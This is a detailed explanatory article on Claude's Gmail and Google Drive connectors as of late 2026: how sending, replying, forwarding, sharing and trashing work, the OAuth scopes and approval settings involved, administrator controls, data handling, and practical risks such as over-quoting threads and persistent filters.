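# Claude's ability to send Gmail messages and manage Google Drive files

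## What Anthropic announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI assistant, could send email from a user's linked Gmail account and manage files in a linked Google Drive. Claude could already search and read a user's mail, and for some months it had also been able to save drafts in Gmail, but the user had to open each draft and send it.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude could send, reply to and forward messages in Gmail, and share files with other people, move them or put them in the trash in Google Drive. According to Anthropic's support article *Use Google Workspace connectors*, which gives the fullest account of the change, Claude by default asks for the user's approval before each of these actions. The exception is Auto mode, where an automated check replaces most of these requests. On business accounts, administrators decide whether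 members may waive the approval.

The announcement was a short post on the social network X. traeai (2026), a Chinese site that reposts AI news, kept the full text, with a time stamp of 8:06 p.m. on 18 August and a count of about 679,000 views. Anthropic gave one example, asking Claude to reply to a thread, and added, "You control when it needs your approval." The post ended, "Available on all paid plans." Much of the later confusion comes from those two sentences. The date is firm, since Miranda (2026) covered the news for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual the same day in *Claude ahora puede enviar tus correos de Gmail sin pedirte permiso*, and Gangwar (2026) linked to the post the next morning in *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive*.

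Anthropic's *Release notes*, its running list of updates to Claude, do not mention the change. The two entries for August 2026 are a security scanner for add-ons, on the 6th, and a memory update, on the 25th. The omission does not seem to reflect a policy, because the notes had a full entry on 7 July for the equivalent feature in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite. Claude could send Outlook mail six weeks before it could send Gmail. Before any member could use the Microsoft tools, an administrator of the customer's Microsoft accounts had to consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator had to switch the tools on.

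### Terms and plans

A connector links Claude to an outside service once a user turns it on and signs in. According to Anthropic's general guide, Claude can then retrieve data from the service and take actions there, but only those the user could already take. Each connector depends on an MCP server, a program that offers a service's tools to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links. Google runs the servers for Gmail and Drive. Anthropic writes in its Drive documentation that "Google builds and runs the connector."

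A tool call is a request by Claude for a connector to do one thing, such as send a message. Answering a colleague's last email usually takes several tool calls, to search for the email, read the thread and then reply. An OAuth scope is a named permission that the user grants an app at Google's sign-in screen, such as permission to read or compose mail. An approval prompt is Claude's request for the user to allow or deny an action before Claude takes it. The user can approve the action with "Allow once" or "Always allow", and "Always allow" turns off the prompt for that tool until the user changes the setting back. Prompt injection is text that someone places in an email, file or web page to make an AI follow their instructions instead of the user's.

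Individuals use Claude on the Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan, and organizations use Team or Enterprise. Anthropic split Ultra off from Max on 30 October 2026, so earlier statements about Max cover both plans. Owners administer a Team or Enterprise account, and exactly one of them is the Primary Owner. An Owner has to enable the Gmail and Drive connectors before anyone else in the organization can use them. Each member normally still has to sign in to Google personally before Claude can access their mailbox.

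### From reading to sending

Claude gained access to Gmail and Google Calendar on 15 April 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced an integration with Google Workspace, Google's set of office services, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs. Anthropic had already linked Claude to Google Docs. The new integration was a beta for paying users, and Anthropic's examples all involved finding information: a sales team reviewing past correspondence before a client meeting, and parents scanning their mail and calendars for commitments. Digital Watch's *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs* noted at the time that Claude could not send emails or schedule events. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* still said that Claude could not create or modify emails or calendar events.

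In February 2026, Anthropic opened connectors to free users, and 9to5Mac listed the Google Workspace apps among those they could now link. Engadget, in *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier*, interpreted the move as a response to OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT.

Drafting arrived at about the same time, though its exact date is harder to establish. PromptArmor, a firm that tracks the security risks of connectors, lists in its catalog a Gmail connector by Google, added on 18 March 2026, with five tools that let Claude search threads, open a thread, list labels, list drafts and create a draft. None of the tools could send email. Shortly before the August launch, Fyxer, which sells its own AI email assistant, wrote in a blog post that "Claude drafts, but it does not send."

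In early December 2026, the *Gmail* page in Anthropic's public connector directory listed 24 tools, up from the five PromptArmor had recorded. Three of them, send_message, reply and forward, are the ones from the announcement. Others trash messages, mark them as spam or create filters, and Anthropic didn't mention any of these in the X post. The directory's *Google Drive* page lists 11 tools, including share_file, trash_file and update_file.

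When Claude could only draft emails, the user could fix a bad one with a minute of editing before sending it. Now that Claude can also send emails, a bad one can reach a client before the user has read it, depending on the approval settings.

### Who can use it

In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon reported for the news site 9to5Google that sending was "only available on paid Claude plans." He was following the X post, and his report fairly reflected what Anthropic had announced as of launch day.

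Anthropic's later statements describe wider availability. In the support article, the company describes the Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors as "available for all users on Claude and Claude Desktop", with the same wording in the copies of 29 October and 27 November 2026. Its list of Free plan features includes connecting Google Workspace services. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026), a set of instructions from 8 September, told readers that they did not need a paid subscription.

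Free users can connect Gmail and Drive. It is slightly less certain that the six new actions work on the Free plan, because Anthropic's support article describes the connectors in general and doesn't specifically cover sending on that plan. But Anthropic lists sending and file sharing there as ordinary functions without excluding any plan, while noting exceptions for other functions, such as opening attachments. All plans therefore probably have the new actions now. Anthropic may have widened access after the launch, or the X post may have understated which plans had access from the start. The company's pages don't explain the difference.

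On Team and Enterprise plans, every member has a paid seat, but no one can connect Gmail until an Owner enables it.

### Anthropic's outdated Gmail page

As of 1 December 2026, Anthropic's technical documentation page for the Gmail connector still contradicted the August announcement: "Claude reads and searches email only; it can't create, send, or modify messages." The page also lists the connector as available only on paid plans.

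The support article is more reliable than the documentation page, which conflicts with Anthropic's own announcement and with its connector directory, where the sending tools are listed by name. Gangwar's report for Android Authority also includes a screenshot of Claude replying to an email in Gmail. The documentation page was already wrong before August, since Claude had been able to create drafts for months. Its plan list includes Ultra, which did not exist until the end of October, so Anthropic edited the page more than two months after the launch without correcting the old description. Between late October and late November, Anthropic also updated the support article to cover Auto mode and a new ability to open attachments.

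The Drive documentation has a milder version of the same fault. It covers searching, reading and creating files but leaves out sharing and trashing them, so it is incomplete but not false.

The Gmail error could do some harm, because an Owner who reads the documentation before enabling the connector would reasonably conclude that it carries no risk of unwanted mail and might see no reason to restrict the sending tools. Anthropic does let Owners restrict them, and its guide to connectors gives the typical example of an organization that lets Claude search and summarize email but not send it.

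### Press and user reaction

Most of the first headlines were about permission. Schoon's included "even without your approval", and he warned in the article that Claude could send a response "sight-unseen." Miranda's headline translates as "Claude can now send your Gmail emails without asking your permission." TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* used nearly the same words on 19 August. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) was more exact in *Sur Gmail, Claude peut désormais prendre le contrôle quasi-total de vos e-mails*, on the French site Clubic, writing that Claude could send emails without approval each time "si vous l'autorisez" (if you allow it).

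According to Anthropic's support article at launch, Claude asked before each send by default. The headlines described sending without asking as though it were the normal setting, although both Schoon and TechRadar reported the default further down. Anthropic is partly to blame, because "You control when it needs your approval" doesn't explain what happens if a user never changes the settings. Gangwar presented review before sending as something users could choose, and seems to have assumed that Claude sent without asking by default. The headlines are more accurate now. Since late October 2026, Auto mode has been the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in that mode Claude can send an email without asking.

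TechRadar collected complaints from people who had replied to Anthropic on X. One wrote that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next." Another did not want Claude to answer clients, for fear that it would invent something or give away the user's costs or another client's intellectual property. A journalist selected these two remarks, so they are weak evidence of how users in general felt, and TechRadar itself called opinion divided. The second complaint still deserves an answer, which Anthropic's pages only partly provide. Anthropic stresses that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions", meaning that it cannot open anything the user could not open. But a consultant's mailbox might hold confidential papers from two competing clients. Claude may read both sets, and the account's permissions do not stop it from quoting one client's papers in a message to the other, so the consultant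 has to rely on reading the message before it goes out.

In the first week, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* advised readers to try the feature before relying on it and to have Claude ask for approval every time. It cited the risk of invented content and a recently reported flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that might let a rogue extension make Claude send mail without the user's knowledge. That flaw was in a separate product from the Gmail connector, and the writer was speculating when linking the two. Claude asked for approval by default in August, so users could follow the advice on approval without changing any settings. For users whose sessions now start in Auto mode, Anthropic's instructions are to switch to Manual mode or, where the option is available, set the tool's permission to "Always ask". Three weeks after Tom's Guide, Engadget suggested keeping approval on at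 first and loosening it once the replies seemed good enough.

Hawkins (2026), in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail*, later warned readers of the technology site BGR that Anthropic could use the content of their emails to train its models. Anthropic says in the support article that it does not train on data that comes through the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors. However, if people on individual plans have allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may use whatever they paste from an email into the chat, and any answer from Claude that includes specific information from the connectors, such as a summary of an email. Hawkins was therefore wrong about emails read through the connector, but partly right about what Claude writes from them. He also passed on a smaller complaint from a user who found that Claude had signed off emails with "cheers", a word that person had never used.

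## How Claude connects to a Google account and where the data goes

Connecting Claude to Gmail or Drive takes a few clicks, though in a business it often involves two administrators. On a Team or Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic, an Owner must enable Gmail before it appears in a member's list of connectors. The member then opens the connector directory, selects Gmail, signs in on Google's own page and grants the permissions listed there. People on individual plans start at the directory. Gmail and Drive are separate connectors, so a user can link one without the other and switch each on or off in a particular conversation.

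### Sign-in and tokens

Claude does not receive the user's Google password. Sign-in uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another. To use it, a company registers its app with Google and receives a credential called an OAuth client. Google's *Manage OAuth Clients* compares the client ID to the app's username and the client secret to its password. The company also registers the address where Google may send its response after a sign-in. Google refuses any request that gives a different address, which makes it harder for an impostor to pose as Claude and collect the response.

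When the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the user's permission. Claude includes this token in its requests to Gmail or Drive, and Google checks it instead of asking the user to sign in each time. An access token expires after about an hour. To avoid hourly sign-ins, an app also needs a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. According to Google's setup guide for Workspace MCP servers, Google issues a refresh token only if the app requests offline access during sign-in.

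Anthropic tells users that once they connect Gmail, they can use it in any conversation, so the connector almost certainly stores a refresh token. The permission therefore outlasts the chat in which the user first needed it, and can still work after weeks without use.

### What happens in a tool call

Google runs a separate MCP server for each Workspace product. Google's *MCP Reference* describes the Drive server as a proxy that passes requests from an AI application to Drive and returns the results in a form the application can use. The application can request a list of the server's tools and the details each tool needs. The Drive server has two addresses, one for applications that cannot display Google's own confirmation requests.

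When a user asks Claude to save meeting notes in Drive, Claude sends a request that names the create_file tool and supplies a title and the text, with the access token in the header. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the token must carry one of three scopes that allow an app to write to Drive. If it does, the server creates the file and returns its ID, owner and link, and whether the user may edit or trash it. Claude can then give the user the link.

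Google opened the Workspace MCP server to outside developers as a public preview on 1 May 2026, according to Google's *New* (2026). PromptArmor's catalog lists Claude's Gmail and Drive connectors from 18 March, so Anthropic probably had access to the server before the preview.

Most people use the ready-made connectors in Anthropic's directory. Google's guide describes setting up a custom connector instead, for which the customer creates an OAuth client and enters its ID and secret in Claude. This takes more work and, according to Google, requires a paid Claude plan, but the customer chooses the scopes and so knows exactly what the connector may do.

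### What limits Claude's access

Claude can complete an action only if the user's Google account is allowed to do it, the granted scopes cover it, and the connector has a tool for it.

The account's permissions matter most in Drive. If a colleague has given the user view-only access to a spreadsheet, Claude can read it but cannot change it. Permissions offer much less protection in Gmail, because people can normally read everything in their own mailbox and write to anyone.

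Scopes limit what an app can do with the user's rights. A user may be able to delete any file in their Drive, but an app with read-only permission cannot delete one for them. The table lists the main scopes, based on Google's published descriptions for Gmail and Drive.

| Scope | What an app may do | Sending, trashing and sharing | Google's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | None | Restricted |
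| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Sending | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without using the trash | Sending and trashing messages | Restricted |
| drive.readonly | See and download all files | None | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only the files used with the app | Trashing and sharing, for those files | Non-sensitive |
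| drive | See, edit, create and delete all files | Trashing and sharing, for any file where the user has the right | Restricted |

Google's short descriptions of the Drive scopes don't mention sharing. Sharing changes who can open a file, so a read-only scope doesn't allow it. To share a file, an app needs the `drive` scope, or `drive.file` if the file has already been used with the app.

A scope's class determines how closely Google examines an app before approving it. Restricted scopes give wide access to personal data and require the strictest review, including a security assessment if the app stores the data on servers or transmits it. The gmail.send scope lets an app send email but not read it, and Google puts it in the less strict "sensitive" class. The ranking seems to follow how much private data an app can access. It is a poor guide to how much trouble the app can cause, since an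 app with gmail.send could email all of a user's clients.

Google has no scope that allows drafting without sending, so an app that only saves drafts has to request gmail.compose or a broader scope. In August 2026, Google's instructions for the Gmail server specified gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, although none of the nine tools they listed could send a message. A user could therefore have granted permission to send without getting a connector that could do so.

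The same was probably true of Claude in the months when it could draft emails but not send them. It lacked a tool for sending, but people who connected Gmail in the spring had most likely already agreed on Google's sign-in screen to let it send email. Anthropic's support article still has a note confirming that this screen mentions permission to send email.

Drive's tools changed in a similar way. PromptArmor lists seven for the connector it added to its catalog in March, all for finding, reading, downloading or creating files and checking their details. The current directory has four more: copy_file, share_file, trash_file and update_file. Anthropic warns there that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they won't change. Google does not need to ask for consent again if the user's existing scopes cover a new tool. Owners who want to keep a connector to reading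 and searching should check its tool list from time to time.

### The scopes of Anthropic's own connectors

Anthropic's connector documentation does not list the scopes that its ready-made Gmail and Drive connectors request. For customers who build a custom connector, Google's setup guide recommends gmail.readonly and gmail.compose for Gmail, and drive.readonly and drive.file for Drive.

The ready-made Gmail connector probably requests more than the two recommended scopes. It has tools to trash messages and create filters, which, by Google's descriptions, need gmail.modify and gmail.settings.basic, a scope for changing mail settings. This inference isn't certain, because Google's guide may be incomplete. The Gmail tools in Google's August instructions include one for labeling messages, which neither recommended scope obviously covers.

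For Drive, the choice of scope would affect how much damage a mistake could do. With drive.readonly and drive.file, Claude could read the user's whole Drive but could trash or share only files already used with it, such as a report it had created. With the full drive scope, it could trash any file that the user could. Anthropic describes sharing, moving and trashing files without any such restriction, which suggests the full scope. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access if their app only uploads, downloads or deletes specific files or creates folders. Claude's search covers the whole Drive, which gives Anthropic a reason to request broad read access but would not by itself justify broad edit access.

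Google shows users the requested permissions at sign-in, so they don't have to rely on these inferences. A request to "see, edit, create, and delete all" Drive files is a request for the full scope.

### Controls for the Google administrator

In a business that uses Google Workspace, the Google administrator can block Claude even after an Owner has enabled the connector. The member then gets a message that the institution's administrator needs to review "Claude for Google Drive". According to Anthropic, the administrator can fix this by opening the third-party app settings in Google's Admin console, adding Claude by name and marking it as "Trusted". The change takes about 15 minutes to apply. The same approval covers live editing in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides.

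For AI agents in Workspace, Google defines "Trusted" as access to all services, including the restricted scopes, and it describes access for ordinary apps as similar. The alternatives are "Blocked" and "Specific Google data", which limits an agent to the scopes that the administrator names. A cautious administrator might want to use "Specific Google data" to let Claude read Drive files without changing them. However, Anthropic's instructions don't cover this setting, and without a published list of scopes the administrator would have to work out by trial and error which ones the connector needs. The connector might not work at all if Google refused one of them.

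Google has since introduced an AI control center in the Admin console, where administrators can review the security and governance settings for generative AI and agents in one place. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) announced it on 4 May and describes it as a tool for enterprise customers, especially those with strict security and compliance requirements.

Google also requires developers to identify AI agents. If an OAuth client calls the Workspace MCP servers for a signed-in user, its developer must have selected "Use this client for an AI-powered agent", or Google may reject the requests. Developers whose client also serves ordinary features have to create a separate one for the agent. Businesses that use the ready-made connectors don't manage the OAuth client, so only those with a custom connector must select the option themselves. Google's August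 instructions for the Gmail server did not include this step, so an administrator who set up a custom connector that summer should check the setting if Claude can no longer reach Gmail.

### Storage and training

When Claude reads an email or a file, the text is sent from Google's server to Anthropic's. Anthropic encrypts this copy and stores it with the chat. Deleting the chat deletes the copy, while the original remains in Gmail or Drive. Anthropic also says that Claude retrieves data only when a request calls for it, and only the minimum it needs. Users can check part of this because Claude cites the emails and files it used.

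When a user attaches a Drive file to a chat, Claude reads the current version each time the user sends a message, according to Anthropic, so it also sees later edits. If the user loses access to the file, its preview disappears from the chat, but the conversation history stays. A business that withdraws an employee's access to a confidential file therefore does not remove the passages Claude has already quoted or summarized. Users can add Drive files through the connector only to private projects (collections of chats and reference files), not to shared ones, which limits one way such material could spread.

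Anthropic's rule against training on connector data has an exception for pasted text and Claude's answers, but it applies only to individual plans where the user has allowed training. Anthropic describes this permission as the user's choice, whereas Hawkins reported that the setting is on by default, so it may be on for people who have never checked it.

Google's rules for companies that obtain Workspace data explicitly cover MCP. These companies may not sell the data, use it for advertising, or use it to train or improve an AI model, other than a personalized model for the same user. Their staff may not read the data unless the user has explicitly agreed, the law or a security investigation requires it, or the company has aggregated and anonymized the data for internal use. Companies must also encrypt stored data and tokens, take measures against prompt injection, and promptly tell Google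 about any unauthorized access.

This last rule is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exception for Claude's answers. Google's rule probably does not apply to text that a user copies from Gmail by hand, because that text does not come through the connector. But when Claude summarizes an email it read through the connector, the summary is based on data from Google's servers, and the rule has no exception for people who allow general training. Anthropic may regard the summary as Claude's own output rather than Workspace data, but its support article does not explain how the two policies fit together. For someone with sensitive mail on an individual plan, the simplest solution is to turn training off.

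### Audit records

Google's setup guide mentions one record for organizations, the OAuth log events, which a Workspace administrator can review in Google's security investigation tool. Google recommends using them to diagnose connection errors. They cover app authorization, so an administrator can't count on them to show what Claude wrote in an email or why it shared a file.

Anthropic's articles about the Gmail and Drive connectors do not describe a log of Claude's actions separate from the chat. The chat contains the user's request and the data Claude retrieved, but the user can delete it. A law firm or bank that has to account for every outgoing message should ask Anthropic what its plan records before an Owner enables the sending tools.

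### Revoking access

To end the connection to a Google account, the user opens the connector's page in Claude and selects "Disconnect", which signs Claude out of Google. "Remove" takes the connector off the user's Claude account. Switching a connector off in the menu below a chat leaves the Google account connected.

The user can also withdraw the permission at Google by finding Claude among the account's third-party connections and selecting "Delete all connections". Anthropic suggests this for people who still have trouble after disconnecting and reconnecting in Claude, which implies that something may remain at Google after the user disconnects in Claude. Doing both is therefore the safer way to end the access for good.

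An Owner can disable the connectors for the whole organization in Claude's settings, and the Google administrator can set the app to "Blocked". A business with a custom connector can also delete its OAuth client. Every access and refresh token that Google issued through that client then stops working for all users at once. The business can restore the client within 30 days.

After a user disconnects their Google account, emails and files that Claude has already retrieved stay on Anthropic's servers until the user deletes the chats that contain them.

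## How Claude sends, replies to and forwards email

When Claude answers an email, only its last tool call affects anyone else. Suppose the owner of a small design studio asks Claude to answer an email from Dana, a client, about the delivery date, tell her that 14 January works, and copy in Tom, a colleague.

### Finding and reading the email

Claude starts with search_threads, the connector's search tool. The tool uses Gmail's search syntax, so Claude has to turn the request into a query such as `from:dana newer_than:14d`. According to Google, a search returns 20 threads by default and 50 at most, with the subject, date, people and a short snippet of each message, but not the full text. It also skips spam, trash and drafts by default, so if Gmail has put Dana's email in spam, Claude will find it only by deliberately searching there.

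Next, Claude opens the thread with get_thread, which returns the messages in order, each with its sender, recipients, date, text, and the names and types of any attachments. Labels show which messages the owner sent. Google leaves drafts out of the thread, so Claude can miss the owner's half-written reply to Dana unless it also calls a separate tool that lists drafts.

The thread can also include Bcc recipients, whom the other recipients cannot see. If the owner blind-copied an accountant on an earlier quote to Dana, Claude may know about it, and the tool does not prevent Claude from mentioning the accountant in its reply.

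Claude still needs Tom's address, because the email tools accept plain addresses, not names. If Tom has taken part in the thread, his address is there, usually with his full name beside it. Otherwise Claude has to search the mailbox for him, and could pick the wrong Tom.

### The proposed email

Claude now writes the reply and puts it into a tool call. *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, Google's setup guide for developers, refers readers to Google's Gmail reference for each tool's fields, which an application can also request from the server. The table below follows the reference entry for create_draft, which saves an email without sending it. The three sending tools presumably need much the same information, though their fields may differ; for instance, the reply tool might fill in the recipients automatically.

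| Field | Rule in Google's entry for create_draft | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| to | Plain email addresses | dana@example.com |
| cc | Plain email addresses | tom@example.com |
| bcc | Plain email addresses | Empty |
| subject | Blank if Claude gives none | Re: Delivery date |
| body | Plain text | A short note confirming 14 January |
| htmlBody | A formatted version of the text | Empty |
| replyToMessageId | ID of the message that the email answers | ID of Dana's latest message |
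| attachments | At most 25 MB in total | None |
| includeSignature | Off unless Claude turns it on | On |

Google tells applications not to use Markdown in the plain text of an email. Chatbots often write in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and headings with pound signs, and Dana would probably see those symbols as typed. The signature field matters more to a business, because if Claude leaves it alone, the draft lacks the owner's usual Gmail signature, including any phone number or confidentiality notice in it.

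If the owner had asked for a draft, Claude would stop at create_draft and could pass on the link that Gmail returns.

Google's entry for create_draft also lists two more scopes that the tool accepts, gmail.drafts and gmail.drafts.create. If they work as their names suggest, an app can now save a draft without permission to send email. Google's setup guide doesn't recommend either scope for the Gmail server, so few custom connectors are likely to use them yet.

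### Approval and the Sent folder

By default, outside Auto mode, Claude shows an approval prompt at this point and sends nothing until the owner allows it. Google's server can also request its own confirmation before an application sends email. If the wording is wrong, the owner can deny the request and tell Claude what to change.

After the call goes through, Gmail sends the email from the owner's address and keeps a copy in the Sent folder. The copy looks like any other sent email, showing Dana and Tom as recipients and the time it was sent. Google's thread tool returns more than a dozen details about each message, but none identifies the program that sent it. For a forwarded email, the details include the original message's ID, which helps if the user later needs to check what was sent.

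An owner who wants a record that outlasts the chat can ask Claude to put a Gmail label such as "Sent by Claude" on each email it sends. The connector can create and apply labels, which recipients do not see.

### What sending, replying and forwarding disclose

A new email contains only what Claude puts in it. Claude may include too much, particularly if it has read a lot of other mail before writing, but the user can check for this by reading the text and the attachments.

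A reply usually includes older text. When Claude drafts a reply with create_draft, Google combines the new text with the body of the original message. Dana wrote that message, but if Claude copies Tom, he may be seeing it for the first time. If it quotes three earlier emails about the studio's prices, he gets those too. Copying someone into a reply can therefore disclose almost as much as forwarding, although it feels like a smaller step. Dana also sees Tom's address unless Claude puts him in Bcc.

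Each message in a long exchange tends to quote the ones before it, so forwarding the latest message can pass on the whole thread. Suppose the studio's owner asks Claude to forward Dana's approval of a design to a printing company. The printer needs only one sentence, but the text below it might include the studio's fee and Dana's doubts about the printer's last job. Claude's note at the top might say only that the design is approved, so a user who reads just that note before clicking "Allow once" has not checked the riskier text below it.

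When the recipient needs only one fact, asking Claude to write a new email containing it is safer than forwarding the original. Forwarding makes sense when the recipient needs the original wording, as a lawyer might. In that case, the user should read the quoted text to the end before approving the email.

### The other Gmail tools

In June 2026 Google listed ten tools on the Gmail server, for searching, reading, drafting and labeling email. By late November its setup guide listed 30, six more than Anthropic's directory shows for Claude. Most of the new tools change the user's mailbox without contacting anyone.

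Claude can put a single message or a whole thread in the trash, and can mark either as spam. Google warns that a search for unstarred mail also finds any thread with at least one unstarred message, even if other messages in it have stars. If Claude trashed those whole threads, it would trash the starred messages too.

Google's guide lists tools for taking mail out of the trash, but Anthropic's page doesn't list them for Claude. Claude may still have them. Anthropic's page leaves out seven of Google's tools, and six of those would come after its last entry in alphabetical order, so the page may show a shortened list. Either way, the user can restore a message from the Trash folder in Gmail until Gmail permanently deletes it.

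Claude can archive Gmail messages, as Engadget reports, but it does so with labels because there is no archiving tool. Gmail treats the inbox as a label and archives a message when that label is removed. According to Google's June descriptions, a label that an application adds to a thread also applies to later messages in that thread.

### Why filters last longer than the conversation

A Gmail filter is an instruction to act on every incoming message that meets certain criteria. The sample filter in Google's *Manage Gmail filters* labels mail from one address as important and removes it from the inbox.

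Once Claude has created a filter, Gmail itself applies it to new mail, even after the user closes the chat, deletes it or disconnects Claude from Google. A bad filter therefore keeps affecting new messages until someone notices, whereas other mistakes with Claude's Gmail tools mostly affect existing messages.

The studio owner might ask Claude in December to keep a supplier's constant promotions out of the inbox over the holidays. Claude creates a filter for the supplier's address, and the owner forgets about it. In March, the supplier announces a price increase from the same address, and Gmail keeps that email out of the inbox too. The owner has no reason to connect the missing email with the December request, and if the chat is gone, Claude has no record of why the filter exists.

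Claude can list a user's filters, but neither Google nor Anthropic lists a tool for deleting one, so the user has to delete filters in Gmail's settings. Anyone who lets Claude create filters should review them there occasionally.

Businesses with a custom connector can prevent the problem by leaving out the gmail.settings.basic scope, which Google's guide says is necessary only for creating filters. Since August, Google has added gmail.modify to the guide's recommended scopes.

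### Attachments

At first, Claude could see the name and type of an email attachment but could not open it. This was a serious problem for the studio owner, because a client's actual request is often in the attached brief. A user who wanted Claude to read the brief had to download it from Gmail and upload it to the chat.

By late November 2026, Claude could open attachments of up to about 12 MB each. In an ordinary chat, according to Anthropic, this works only if the user has turned on code execution and file creation. Some organizations don't have access to attachment reading, and it doesn't work if an organization blocks Claude from reading email or requires approval each time. At a company with strict rules for reading mail, Claude will therefore probably answer from the message text alone.

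Outgoing attachments have a separate limit, now 25 MB in total per email. Google advises applications to upload anything larger to Drive and insert a link. In July, Google still noted that create_draft did not support attachments.

Because of the two limits, Claude might forward some files that it cannot read. For example, if Dana sends an 18 MB presentation, Claude cannot open it. Gmail's own forward button includes attachments, and if Claude's forward tool does the same, Claude could forward the presentation to the printer having seen only its name. It is safer for the user to open such a file before approving the forward.

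### Quotas and large mailboxes

Google limits how many requests an application can make to Gmail, and Anthropic warns that these limits apply to Claude. Google adjusted its quotas for Gmail, Calendar and Drive from 1 May 2026 and introduced usage tiers, partly to prevent applications from moving large amounts of data by accident. It expects less than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier. Anthropic could well be among them because it has so many users, but it does not mention a tier on its pages. The tiers were part of a wider change in late November, when Google made its Workspace MCP servers generally available, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

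Someone who asks Claude to answer one email is unlikely to notice a quota, but may notice one on a larger job. If the studio owner wants a summary of 2,000 threads with past clients, Claude needs at least 40 searches to list them, at 50 threads a search, and then another call for each thread it reads in full. Anthropic warns that performance may vary with large mailboxes and that complex queries may take several calls. It also says that Claude may not support some advanced Gmail filters, so a search that works in Gmail could fail in Claude.

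Claude's email counts may also be too low. Google describes the number of results returned with a search as an estimate and a lower bound, and suggests that applications report 500 as "500+". For a large job, giving Claude a narrow date range or a single client works better and makes the answer easier to check.

### Whether the user can recall an email

Neither Google's tool list nor Anthropic's includes a way to recall a sent email. Claude can move the user's own copy to the trash, but the recipients will still have theirs.

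Gmail's "Undo" button works because Gmail waits a few seconds after the user clicks "Send". Neither Anthropic nor Google describes a similar delay for email that Claude sends, so users should treat their approval as final. If Claude gives Dana the wrong date, the owner can only send a correction.

A document shared as a Drive link is easier to take back than an attachment because the owner can remove access later, although this doesn't help if the recipient has already downloaded it.

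### Whether recipients can tell that an AI wrote it

Dana will probably not be able to tell that an AI wrote the email. It comes from the owner's address, and create_draft has no field for disclosing this. Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions Gmail adding a notice to Claude's emails by default. An email's technical headers sometimes show that it came through a program, but few people read them, and they wouldn't show whether a person had written or checked the text.

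Google has taken a more open approach with Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks. On 17 August 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement, it said that the tool would be able to send emails as well as draft them. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) also introduced a test version of a setting that shows an automation's actions under the automation's name, with information about its owner. The setting is on by default for new automations, and administrators can turn it off. Google also adds an identifier for the automation to the audit record of each email it sends.

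These rules cover Studio's automations, not Claude. Google's guide to the Gmail server mentions "agent attribution" and audit logging among administrators' controls over outside AI agents, but it doesn't explain whether recipients can see the attribution or only the administrator can. A business that wants clients to know when Claude has written to them can check what recipients see by sending a test message to an outside address.

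Users who want to disclose Claude's involvement can tell it to add a disclosure to each email. This should go in the body because a notice in the Gmail signature may be missing from emails Claude sends.

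## How Claude shares, moves and trashes Drive files

Mistakes in Drive are easier to correct than mistakes in email, since the user can withdraw access to a shared file, but they can be harder to notice. For example, moving a file to another folder can let new people open it even though no one decided to share it.

### The Drive tools

Anthropic's connector directory gives only the names of the 11 Drive tools, so the descriptions below rely on Google's tool reference and Anthropic's support article. The first six tools only find or read files.

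| Tool | What Claude can do with it |
|---|---|
| search_files | Find files by title, text, type, date, folder or owner |
| list_recent_files | List recent files |
| get_file_metadata | Check details such as a file's owner and folder |
| get_file_permissions | See who has access and in what role |
| read_file_content | Read a file's text |
| download_file_content | Download a file's content |
| create_file | Create or upload a file, or create a folder |
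| copy_file | Copy a file |
| update_file | Change an existing file, probably including its folder |
| share_file | Give someone access |
| trash_file | Put a file in the trash |

In late November 2026, Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* listed 15 tools, ten of which match Anthropic's. The other five include tools for requesting access to a file and uploading a new version of one. Google's list doesn't include share_file, although the guide includes sharing among the sensitive actions that need the user's approval. The list may be incomplete, or Google may offer the sharing tool only to some applications. A business with a custom connector should check that the connector can share files before relying on it.

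Anthropic says Claude can move files, but neither list has a tool for moving them. Claude probably uses update_file, since the update method in Google's Drive API can move a file by changing its parent folder. If update_file works the same way, an approval prompt for a move may mention an update rather than a move. An Owner who blocked the tool to prevent moves would also block any other changes Claude makes with it.

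### What Claude can read

To put a file in the right place, Claude first has to identify it from its details and text. According to Anthropic, Claude extracts only text from Drive files and ignores images inside documents. If a design studio has two versions of a logo presentation with the same captions but different pictures, Claude might mistake one for a duplicate.

When a user attaches a Google file to a chat, Claude receives a Doc as Markdown, a Sheet as CSV (a plain-text table) with every tab included, and a Slides presentation as plain text. Google caps these exports at about 10 MB. Anthropic says that above this limit, Claude gets only the file's name and details. When Claude finds a very large file by searching, it may receive only part of the text. Attached files must also fit in the conversation's context window, the amount of text Claude can handle at once.

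Claude can't see comments or suggested edits through the Drive connector. If a colleague has left the comment "don't send this yet" on a report, Claude will miss it unless the user has also turned on the separate Google Docs connector, which can read comments.

### Sharing a file

Sharing a file gives someone a role. According to Google, a viewer can open the file, a commenter can also leave comments, and an editor can change the contents. By default, editors can also share the file and change other people's permissions.

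Google says the tool that shows Claude who has access to a file uses "reader" for a viewer and "writer" for an editor. If share_file uses the same names, a user who approves "writer" is letting the recipient edit the file. The viewer role is safer, but viewers can still download, print and copy the file unless its owner turns this off.

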